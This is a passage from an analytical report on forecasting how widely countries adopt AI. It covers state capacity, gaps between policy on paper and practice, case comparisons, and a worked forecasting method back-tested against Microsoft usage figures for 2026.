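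State capacity has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income, which leaves 38% of its variation unrelated to income, compared with 17% for the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. It could therefore add more to a forecast that already uses income. The main drawback is that the scores are old. As of July 2026, the copy that Our World in Data (2023) publishes ended in 2015.

### Form without function

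A government can look more capable than it is. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) asked how developing countries and their donors could pursue development for so long while governments gained so little ability to administer anything. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, and this hides the fact that its own do not work. An example would be an anti-corruption commission that has a building, a statute and a website but has brought no prosecutions.

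This can happen without dishonesty. *Looking like a state*, a later book chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, describes governments that copy "best practice" and come to confuse form with function. In a passage quoted in Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, the three writers say donors encourage this because measuring success by money spent or reforms passed is more attractive than measuring it by whether anything works better. Compilers of readiness indexes create a similar incentive when they give points for a published AI strategy.

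Pritchett and colleagues describe a second way that governments stay weak, premature load bearing, in which others expect far too much of a new organisation before it has learned to do its job. Suppose a government sets up an AI office with 12 staff and tells it to put AI into every ministry within a year. The office will probably announce a string of pilots, because it has time for nothing else, and it will not learn how to run a national service.

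States that copy others' institutions sometimes gain real capacity. Japan modelled its navy on Britain's in the late 19th century, and within a few decades had one of the strongest in the world. So a forecaster has to look for signs that copied institutions work, such as whether a government checks what its AI systems achieve. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports that 10 of 36 member countries measure the impact of any of their government AI uses, although half say that evidence of potential savings informs their decisions to adopt. At least eight governments must therefore be getting that evidence from forecasts or from other people's results. Only 15 of the 36 involve a service's users when adding AI to it, and eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

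Mimicry explains only some of the disappointments in the earlier cases. China's idle computing centres contained real chips, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme delivered real drones, though too few. Soviet factories that installed automated machines and switched off half their functions were much closer to mimicry, as was Britain's public register of government algorithms when it held only 33 entries.

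### Rules on paper and what firms experience

The best measurements of the gap between form and function come from business regulation. The World Bank's *Doing Business* project asked experts, mostly lawyers, judges and notaries, how long a procedure should take under each country's rules. The Bank's Enterprise Surveys asked firms how long the same kind of procedure had actually taken. These surveys are nationally representative and had covered 135 countries by 2015, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015).

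*How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared official times with the times firms reported for getting an operating permit, getting a construction permit and importing goods in over 100 countries. The official times barely predicted what firms reported. Reported times also differed widely between firms in the same place. Favoured firms got through quickly almost everywhere, whatever the rules. Disfavoured firms' times varied more, but had no significant correlation with the official figures. In countries with repeated surveys, firms' reported times were as likely to rise as to fall when the official time was cut.

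A reform can improve a country's ranking and change nothing else. In a hypothetical country, the law allows 180 days for a construction permit, but a firm with friends in the ministry gets one in 15 days and a firm without them waits 90 days. If the government cuts the legal time to 100 days, the country rises in the ranking, and both firms wait as long as before. The World Bank ended *Doing Business* in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered some countries' data, including China's.

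The gap between rules and practice also depends on state capacity. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) found that rules and practice were weakly related, and even more weakly where the state was less capable. Where capability was very low and the rules were strict, stricter rules were associated with less compliance. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that the gap among African firms widened as the official burden grew, because heavier procedures gave officials and firms more to bargain over.

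These studies cover permits and imports, and nobody has done the same for AI rules. If the pattern carries over, AI laws are least useful for predicting deployment in the poorer and less capable states where outside advisers most often recommend them. A law there may not affect deployment, whether it is strict or permissive.

### The cases side by side

The table gives one outcome for each case. Some countries appear for what their people do and others for what their governments do.

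| Case | Main input | Outcome measured | Result | What helped or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Scientists, research spending, 6,000 robots by 1980 | Technology in ordinary factories | Behind the West in every major branch by 1969 | Output targets penalised managers for disruption |
| China | Over 500 AI computing centres | Chip time that customers used | 36.8% in 2025 | Unsuitable chips and locations |
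| United States, workers | Most of the world's AI computing power | Workers using generative AI | 43%, first of seven countries | Office jobs and encouragement from employers |
| United States, Replicator | About $1 billion and a two-year deadline | Autonomous systems delivered | Hundreds, against "multiple thousands" | Slow production; no units ready for the drones |
| Ukraine | Little computing power and no leading AI company | AI-equipped drones bought | About 10,000 in 2024 | War, and brigades that chose their own drones |
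| Canada | Leading researchers and an early strategy | Firms using AI | 19.2% in 2026 | Early money went to research |
| United Kingdom | AI strategy and many pilots | Government bodies using AI | 37% of 87 in 2023 | Old systems and unfilled jobs |
| Emirates and Singapore | Infrastructure, training, early government use | Working-age people using AI | 73.3% and 64.3% | Several possible causes, which the data cannot separate |
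| South Korea | High readiness score | Working-age people using AI | 25.9% to 40.6% in about a year | Image craze, then better Korean |
| Health security index | Preparedness score | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Correlation of −0.39, or none with other death estimates | Effective government and low corruption |

Having the skills and systems to use the input is the factor that recurs most often in these cases. British departments could not connect AI to old databases, and one Chinese centre filled up only after the chip maker sent its engineers. Training also matters among European workers, though Henseke points out that his result concerns workplace training in general, so it does not show that countries need AI courses. In South Korea, by contrast, use surged before any training programme could have had an effect.

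Demand from users separates Ukraine from the Soviet Union. Ukrainian brigades wanted drones badly and could pick their supplier, while a Soviet factory manager who installed a new production line risked losing a bonus. Canada lies in between, since many of its firms do not see AI as relevant.

The evidence is more mixed on whether it helps to have someone answerable for results. The British chest X-ray software programme survived long delays because money was reserved for it and hospitals bought the software in groups. But Replicator fell short despite having an owner and a deadline. Chinese local officials were answerable for money invested and server racks installed, so they delivered racks. Making someone answerable probably helps only if they are judged on whether the AI is used.

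The fit between input and need best explains the Canadian and Chinese results. Canada paid for professors when its firms needed help with ordinary tasks, and Chinese local governments bought chips that AI companies avoided. Fit is also the easiest factor to find in hindsight, because an analyst can describe almost any failed programme as a poor fit.

### Where government has to do the work

How well a government carries out its AI plans matters much less for the public's use of AI than for its use in public services or armed forces. In Britain, for example, the public uses AI widely, but government departments have made slow progress in adopting it.

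The number of steps explains much of this. One person can decide to open a chatbot. An AI tool that helps decide benefit claims needs a budget, a contract, a security review, access to records, trained staff and a manager willing to change how the office works. Suppose each of those six steps succeeds 95% of the time in a capable government and 80% of the time in a weaker one. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds 74% of the time in the first (0.95⁶) and 26% in the second (0.80⁶). Steps in real projects are not independent, and a determined minister may push through several at once. The same logic applies to an army that has to buy drones, train crews and rewrite its tactics.

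Armed forces and public services also can't easily deploy AI under a weak government, whereas a person with a phone can still use it. Firms fall in between. They choose their own software, but in some industries they need regulators' approval, and in others the state is their largest customer.

Governments still affect public use of AI through policies that long predate it. Liu and Wang (2025) found that countries with faster internet, wider 4G coverage, higher literacy and better English had more ChatGPT visits per internet user between spring 2023 and spring 2024. Schools and communications policy help to produce all of these conditions. States can also block a service, and the study had to leave out China and other countries with limited access to ChatGPT. Although public use is only weakly linked to a government's AI programme, it may depend a great deal on decades of ordinary policy.

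### Testing the explanation

Explaining a government's AI deployment by its capacity is circular if the capacity was inferred from that deployment. Milder forms of this mistake are common. Brambor notes in *The Lay of the Land* that scholars often infer capacity from policy outcomes, such as low crime or high vaccination rates. To help explain AI use, a capacity measure has to predate that use and be based on something other than technology. Hanson and Sigman's scores for 2015 meet both conditions. Most countries that scored high in 1975 still did in 2015, so an old score is usually informative, though it would miss recent changes such as Ukraine's since 2022.

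A search of the published research found no study that adds government effectiveness to income in explaining national AI use. The closest ones each leave out part of the test:

- Garg and colleagues include government effectiveness for 118 countries, but they use it to explain how much work AI could automate, not how much people use AI.
- Karamujic (2025) found that better governance, on the World Bank's indicators, increased firms' use of cloud computing in 27 EU countries between 2014 and 2021. Cloud computing is a close relative of AI, since many firms reach AI through it, but governance varies much less within the EU than across the world.
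- Liu and Wang tested 20 possible predictors of ChatGPT use, including income, and none of them measures the quality of government.
- Henseke found that a worker's country still predicted AI use after he controlled for education, occupation, industry and workplace, which leaves room for national institutions. He did not test government quality either.

Liu and Wang's results suggest that such a test might find no effect of government effectiveness, even if good government was the original reason for the fast internet and high literacy. They used a lasso regression, which drops predictors that add little, and it kept 11. With those included, income had no detectable effect. An increase of 1% in income per head was associated with 0.04% fewer visits, with a standard error of 0.10. The data are also limited, because English scores existed for only 102 of 179 countries and Liu and Wang predicted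 the rest from income, population and region.

*Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact*, by the Milken Institute, an American think tank, reports the most direct link between institutions and AI use by firms. It uses the institutions component of the institute's *Global Opportunity Index*, which scores how attractive countries are to investors. That component accounts for 71.6% of the variation between countries in the share of firms that have gone beyond basic uses of AI. The share is about a fifth in Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and about a tenth in Greece and Poland. The strongest links were with transparency and public governance, which includes government effectiveness.

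The comparison covers only about 18 countries and does not hold income constant. The institutions score correlates with advanced AI use at 0.85, but it could add a lot to what income explains or almost nothing, depending on how strongly income correlates with that use and with institutions. The institute reports neither correlation. If they are 0.80 and 0.79, adding institutions to income would raise R-squared from 0.64 to about 0.77. If both are 0.90, it would rise only from 0.81 to about 0.82. The data on AI use also come from surveys for Amazon Web Services, which sells AI to firms, although that is more likely to inflate the figures overall than to change the order of countries.

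### Cases that cut against it

Ukraine is the clearest counterexample. Before the full-scale invasion, the World Bank scored Ukraine's government below the world average and the US government far above it, yet Ukraine fielded AI-equipped drones faster. Capacity scores from 2015 or 2021 would have predicted the wrong result. The war changed what officials were willing to do, which measures of peacetime administration do not capture.

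China and Canada had a different problem. Chinese local governments built hundreds of computing centres in about two years, and CIFAR came close to its target for hiring researchers. Both delivered what was planned, but neither plan covered AI use. The Soviet government was similarly effective at generating electricity. State capacity may predict whether a government meets its goals much better than it predicts AI use, because a capable government can fully carry out a badly chosen plan.

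Britain's government scores well above the world average. Its audits make Britain look like stronger evidence against the theory than it is, because few other governments have been examined as closely.

The choice of cases also biases any comparison between them. Several of the cases in the table became well known because they went wrong, and a study of failures alone can't show whether successes shared the same traits. Suppose 10 of 40 government AI programmes failed, and six of those 10 had no single person in charge. If 18 of the 30 successes also had no single person in charge, the rate is 60% in both groups, so this factor doesn't explain the failures.

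Famous cases also make inputs look like worse predictors than they are. The Soviet Union, China's empty data centres and the top-ranked United States in the pandemic attract attention because their results were surprising, while Norway, which has high income, good infrastructure and nearly half of its working-age people using AI, attracts little. If eight out of ten countries with strong inputs go on to use AI widely, and a writer picks both exceptions and one ordinary case, inputs appear to fail two times out of three.

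The table is also too small to test four explanations at once. It has ten rows, but four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so an analyst who already knows the results can nearly always find a combination that fits. All the judgements about what helped or blocked each case, including the one about Ukraine's brigades, were made after the results were known.

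## Making a national forecast

Explaining a country's AI use is easy once the figures are out. A forecast is much harder to reinterpret afterwards if it names a measure, a date and the source that will be used to check it.

### The procedure

The question "What AI user share will Microsoft publish for South Korea for the fourth quarter of 2026?" has an answer that everyone would accept, unlike "Will South Korea lead in AI?" The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of country. For the second quarter of 2026, the survey series that the St. Louis Fed publishes put American use nearly twice as high as Microsoft did. A forecast of 60% for the United States would have been nearly right by the survey and far off by Microsoft's figures. The forecaster should also name the document that will settle the question, since news reports gave two different figures for the United Arab Emirates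 in that quarter.

The forecaster then starts from the latest level, adds recent growth, and makes up to three adjustments:

forecast = T + w × (B − T) + E + I

T is the trend forecast. B is a baseline, the level that the country's income and mix of jobs would suggest, and w is its weight. E adjusts for execution, the government's record of carrying out its plans. I adjusts for inputs such as compute, and is zero unless a shortage of them limits use.

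A forecast based on a trend depends on the dates each figure covers. Microsoft's *Ireland remains a top global market for AI adoption* reported that Irish use had risen 3.8 points to 48.4% in the first quarter of 2026, and projected that it would pass 50% in the next quarter at that rate. But the earlier figure covered the second half of 2025. The midpoints of the two periods, 1 October and mid-February, are four and a half months apart, so use grew by about 2.5 points a quarter. That pace gives 50.9% for the second quarter, while adding the full 3.8 points gives 52.2%. Actual use was 49.9%. Ireland did overtake Norway, which had 49.4%, as Microsoft had said it might.

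### A test on the second quarter of 2026

Microsoft published its figures for late 2025 in January 2026. The test below measures how well a forecaster could have used them to predict the figures for six countries in the second quarter of 2026. The six include the two leaders and South Korea, which has risen unusually fast, so the errors are probably larger than they would be for typical rich countries.

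The trend method assumes that the rise between the two halves of 2025 continues at the same rate. The midpoints of the two halves are six months apart, and the middle of the second quarter of 2026 is seven and a half months after the later midpoint, 1 October. The forecast is therefore the late-2025 level plus 1.25 times the rise. For the United States that is 28.3 + 1.25 × 2.0 = 30.8%.

The job-mix method forecasts AI use from occupational exposure, which also reflects income. Twenty of the top 25 countries in Microsoft's late-2025 ranking have an exposure score from Murugan and colleagues. These 20 countries average 0.324 on exposure and 38.0% on use. Starting from those averages, the forecast rises 2.04 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in exposure, the slope Murugan and colleagues estimated across 106 countries. A line fitted only to the 20 leading countries would be almost flat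 because they span only a narrow range. South Korea has no exposure score, so the method uses Japan's.

The readiness index forecast uses a line fitted to the top 25 countries' AI use in late 2025 and their ranks on the 2025 Oxford Insights index. Ranking ten places higher went with about one more point of use, and the index accounted for less than 2% of the variation. A forecaster in December 2025 would have had worse data, because Iida and colleagues found incorrect scores and rankings in that month's edition and replaced it in January.

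The job-mix and index forecasts also add 2.3 points for growth, which is 1.25 times the rise in the Global North between the two halves of 2025, from 22.9% to 24.7% in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The results come from البيان and, for Japan, from iFeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026).

| Country | Late 2025 | Trend forecast | Job-mix forecast | Index forecast | Result |
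|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.3% | 30.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 36.7% | 38.7% | 40.8% | 40.6% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.9% | 39.3% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.8% | 49.3% | 40.6% | 64.3% |
| Emirates | 64.0% | 69.8% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 73.3% |
| Japan | 19.1% | 22.0% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 24.7% |
| Average error | | 2.4 points | 15.0 points | 14.9 points | |

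A forecast of no change would have missed by 6.4 points, much less than the forecasts from job mix or the index. Giving all six countries the same number, the top-25 average plus 2.3 points, would have missed by 15.2 points. So for these countries, job mix and readiness added almost nothing to knowing that they are rich.

The Emirates account for a large part of the errors. Without them, the trend misses by 2.2 points, job mix by 9.7 and the index by 11.2, the same order of magnitude as before. The 20 reference countries are also a biased group because all of them already used AI widely, which helps explain the forecasts for Japan. But lowering every job-mix forecast by five points would raise the average error to 16.7 because it would worsen the forecasts for France, Singapore and the Emirates.

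Many readers take an index more literally and expect the country in first place to lead in use. A forecast on that basis would give each country the late-2025 user share of the country with the same rank in Microsoft's table, plus 2.3 points. Its average error would have been 21.3 points. The forecast for the United States would have been 66%, twice the actual result.

This comparison favours the trend, which is based on each country's existing AI use. The index did not identify the countries about to beat their trend, which would have made it useful despite this disadvantage. South Korea and the Emirates beat their trends by the most, 3.9 and 3.6 points, but the index ranked them 5th and 19th. The top two on the index, the United States and France, beat theirs by 2.2 and 1.7 points. Six countries are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

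The trend forecasts were too low in all six countries because growth sped up at the start of 2026. Growth then slowed, so continuing the pace between late 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 for one more quarter gives forecasts for 12 countries that are all too high, by 0.6 points on average, though Japan's is only slightly too high. Raising the second set of forecasts to correct for the errors in the first would have made them worse.

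Extending the recent trend also worked well for firms in Canada. Adding the 2024–25 rise in the share using AI to the 2025 figure would have given a 2026 forecast 0.9 percentage points too low, while a forecast based on firms' stated plans was 7.5 points too high. This evidence covers only one country and one year, and a change in the survey question would break the trend.

### How large the adjustments may be

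The baseline should get little weight over a few months and more over several years. If the errors of the trend and the baseline are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

w = (trend error)² ÷ ((trend error)² + (baseline error)²)

With errors of 2.4 points for the trend and 15.0 points for the baseline, the baseline's weight, w, is 0.025. A baseline 10 points above a country's trend forecast therefore raises the forecast by 0.25 points. If the trend's error grows in proportion to time, it reaches 7.7 points after two years and w rises to about 0.21. For a country with no usage data, the forecaster has only the baseline.

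Forecasts for poorer countries should give more weight to income and basic access. Microsoft finds that the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South widens sharply in countries with GDP per head below $20,000. In its first-quarter data, 70.1% of people in the North had basic digital skills and 27.5% of working-age people used AI. In the South the figures were 48.2% and 15.4%. If the South had the North's level of skills and kept its current ratio of AI users to skilled people, 22.4% would use AI. On this rough calculation, skills account for 7 of the 12 points between the two groups. Because skills take years to change, they are much more useful for predicting a poor country's level of AI use than its growth over the next six months.

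In a forecast of public use, an adjustment for government execution should rarely exceed one point over half a year. Between late 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, 23 of the 25 leading countries gained between 2.0 and 3.8 points, with an average of 2.8. Their governments had very different AI programmes, and some of the remaining variation comes from measurement error, so the programmes are unlikely to have made a difference of more than about a point either way. South Korea gained 6.4 points and the United Arab Emirates 6.1, which a one-point adjustment would not have covered. But nobody has shown that government programmes caused those gains, and a forecaster who allowed six points for every country with an active government would be wrong far more often than right.

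Government and military projects need much larger adjustments, because the starting point is usually a plan instead of a trend. A simple method is to multiply the plan by the share of earlier promises that the organisation kept:

expected share = (promises kept + 1) ÷ (promises made + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of promises kept and 2 to the number made stops a short record from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a ministry promised eight AI services and delivered three on time, the expected share is (3 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 40%, so the forecast for a plan of ten more services is that four will arrive on time. The forecaster should count only promises that resemble the new one. For example, 43 of 66 English hospital trusts had their chest X-ray software in use by June 2025. That record is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next purchase of hospital software, but a poor one for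 a drone programme.

A war or another emergency can make an organisation's record obsolete, as it did in Ukraine. The forecaster should then start a new record from the first deliveries after the change and widen the forecast range, since a peacetime ministry's percentage would be of little use.

### The United States and South Korea at the end of 2026

The goal is to forecast the AI user share that Microsoft will publish for each country for the fourth quarter of 2026. The latest published figures are for the second quarter, so the forecast covers two quarters of growth.

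| Step | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Level, second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| Growth in that quarter | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Forecast if growth stays the same | 36.4% | 47.6% |
| Forecast if growth keeps slowing | 35.7% | 45.8% |
| Midpoint | 36.0% | 46.7% |
| Adjustment for job mix | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Adjustment for execution | 0 | 0 |
| Adjustment for inputs | 0 | 0 |
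| Forecast | 36% | 47% |

American growth fell from about 2.0 points a quarter to 1.7, a ratio of 0.85. The "keeps slowing" forecast applies that ratio to each of the next two quarters, adding 1.4 and then 1.2 points. The Korean ratio is 0.82. Growth in the leading countries has sped up once and slowed once in the past year, which gives no strong reason to prefer either assumption, so the forecast takes the midpoint.

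The job-mix baselines are 44.5% for the United States and 43.1% for South Korea. They start from the late-2025 line and add the Global North's growth since then, plus two more quarters at its latest pace. Each baseline has a weight of only 0.025, so it slightly raises the American forecast and slightly lowers the Korean one. South Korea's baseline uses Japan's exposure score, but an error of 0.02 in that score would change the forecast by only 0.1 points.

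South Korea's AI law and strategy committee might justify a small positive adjustment for execution, but any effect they have had so far is already in the trend. Neither South Korea nor the United States gets an adjustment for inputs, because people in both countries can use the leading chatbots. A forecaster who added points for the American lead in compute would have to explain why that lead should start to matter in the next six months when it has not lifted the country above 21st place so far.

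Reasonable ranges, each with about an 80% chance of containing the result, are 33–39% for the United States and 42–52% for South Korea. The Korean range is wider because the trend method made its largest error in the first test on South Korea, and because the country's share is growing twice as fast. The forecast that South Korea will stay ahead is much safer than the forecast of either country's share, since the top of the US range is three points below the bottom of the Korean range.

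### When compute and other inputs limit deployment

Inputs such as compute and talent should count for most in a forecast of which countries will train the most advanced models. Iida and colleagues expect a clearer division between "model makers", the few countries with the resources and talent to build leading AI, and "model takers". A country that lacks chips, money or experienced researchers will probably not produce a leading model. The forecast should count all the chips that a country's developers control, including those they rent in data centres abroad.

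Agents are the use most likely to change the usual answer. An agent may work on one task for hours, reading files, running programs and checking its own output, which takes far more computing than a chatbot's reply. Suppose a chat user needs 10,000 tokens a day and an agent user 5 million, and that each chip processes 1,000 tokens a second when busy and is busy half the time. Each chip then handles about 43 million tokens a day. The 1.1 million people who had used the Pentagon's chatbot site by February 2026 would need about 255 chips if they all chatted every day, and about 127,000 if they all ran agents every day.

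The figures in that example are invented, but they show that a secure government system can need very little compute or a great deal. Agencies that cannot send secret data to a commercial data centre abroad need chips in buildings that their security officials have approved. Chat depends mainly on whether one approved site exists, and the country's total number of chips hardly matters. For agents, a small country with strict rules could run out of capacity long before it ran out of willing users. The forecast should then be the lower of expected demand and the number of users that the approved chips can serve.

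Demand from agents is growing quickly. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the credits customers spend on agentic features at GitHub, Microsoft's site for software developers, more than doubled in the quarter to September 2026. If that growth continues, compute could limit AI use in places where it did not in 2025.

Good evidence from 2026 shows that AI companies are short of compute, but none of it measures how much the shortage reduces AI use in a particular country. Microsoft signed $130 billion of data-centre leases as it raced to meet demand, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026). It also agreed to rent computing from the French AI developer Mistral for billions of dollars, a deal that Digital Journal's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026) presents as reassuring for European users. China had the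 same shortage while some of its computing centres were idle.

A global provider that runs short of compute usually raises prices or limits heavy users everywhere, so the shortage affects Norwegian customers about as much as American ones and barely changes the ranking of countries. AI use still rose in nearly every economy in the second quarter of 2026, according to iFeng. That is only weak evidence about agents, because Microsoft's measure does not record how heavily people use AI. Researchers could look for national limits by comparing prices, waiting lists and usage caps for the same service in different countries.

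Restrictions on foreign models or chips can make domestic capacity matter more, but they limit public use less than one might expect. American AI services are restricted or unavailable in Russia, Belarus and Iran. Microsoft estimates that between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 24.6% in Russia, 27.6% in Belarus and 31.4% in Iran, compared with 18% worldwide. All three countries started from a low level, and Microsoft has little data from Russia and Iran. Use probably grew despite the restrictions because people could turn to DeepSeek and local chatbots. Chip restrictions are more likely to hurt companies that want to run agents at scale, since those companies need much more computing than the public does.

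### Signs that deployment is under way

Usage figures for government and military AI are rare, so a forecaster often has to look for earlier signs. The best signs are commitments that an organisation would not make for a demonstration.

| Sign | What to look for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring budget | Money for AI in the yearly running costs, including support and training | A department can pay for licences that few staff use |
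| Contract past the pilot stage | Renewal at full price, or extension from a few offices to all of them | Large suppliers can add AI to a renewal that would have happened anyway |
| Retired old system | A date when staff stop using the old system and the department stops paying for it | A new system may contain no AI |
| Published usage | Regular counts of active users or cases handled, with the total who could use it | An organisation may publish only its successes |

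Signs of AI deployment appear at different times. A line in next year's budget may come a year before wide use, whereas a department usually retires an old system only after most staff have moved to its replacement. A forecaster who waits for departments to retire old systems will get few false alarms but will often be late.

Usage-based bills are useful because a customer pays only when someone uses the product. Millward reports that the number of customers spending credits on Microsoft's Copilot under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026, but Microsoft did not give the starting number. Microsoft is also preparing to turn on usage-based billing by default for some business licences, so part of the next increase could come from that change in settings. Credits spent per customer would be a better guide.

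An AI budget also has to be judged against the size of the country. Ethiopia has set aside 1.13 billion birr for AI, according to Iida and colleagues, which is about $7.7 million, or roughly six US cents per person. This is better evidence of intent than a strategy with no funding, and it could pay for an institute and a few projects, but it is far too little to put AI into hospitals and schools across the country.

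### Signs that mislead

Announcements are the weakest evidence because a government can make one before it has a supplier, a budget or a willing user. A forecaster should record the promised date, then ignore the announcement until money is spent or users appear. The forecaster can later use the date to track whether the organisation keeps its promises.

Chip orders and data-centre leases show that someone expects demand, and they may predict well how much computing a company will be able to sell, but they do not show where its customers live. Microsoft's leases will serve users in many countries, and a government may order chips to meet a capacity target, as Chinese local authorities did. Sales are better evidence. In the quarter when Microsoft signed the leases, its cloud segment's revenue rose 32% to $39.3 billion, although that total includes a lot of non-AI computing.

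A published strategy is informative only when it has features such as a budget and a named owner. Policy index scores can hide how little those features relate to use. Egypt and Serbia both score 100 for policy capacity on the Oxford index, the same as the United Kingdom and Australia. Switzerland scores 39, yet 37.8% of its working-age people used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.1% in Germany, which scores 84.5, and 31.3% in the United States, which scores 92.5.

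Companies can also use AI widely without a strategy. Jing (2026), in *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds*, reports that Taiwanese workers are adopting AI faster than their employers are planning for it. In such a place, a forecaster who waited for company strategies would miss much of the existing use. Companies without a strategy may still struggle at the next stage, when they have to connect AI to their records and decide who is responsible for the results.
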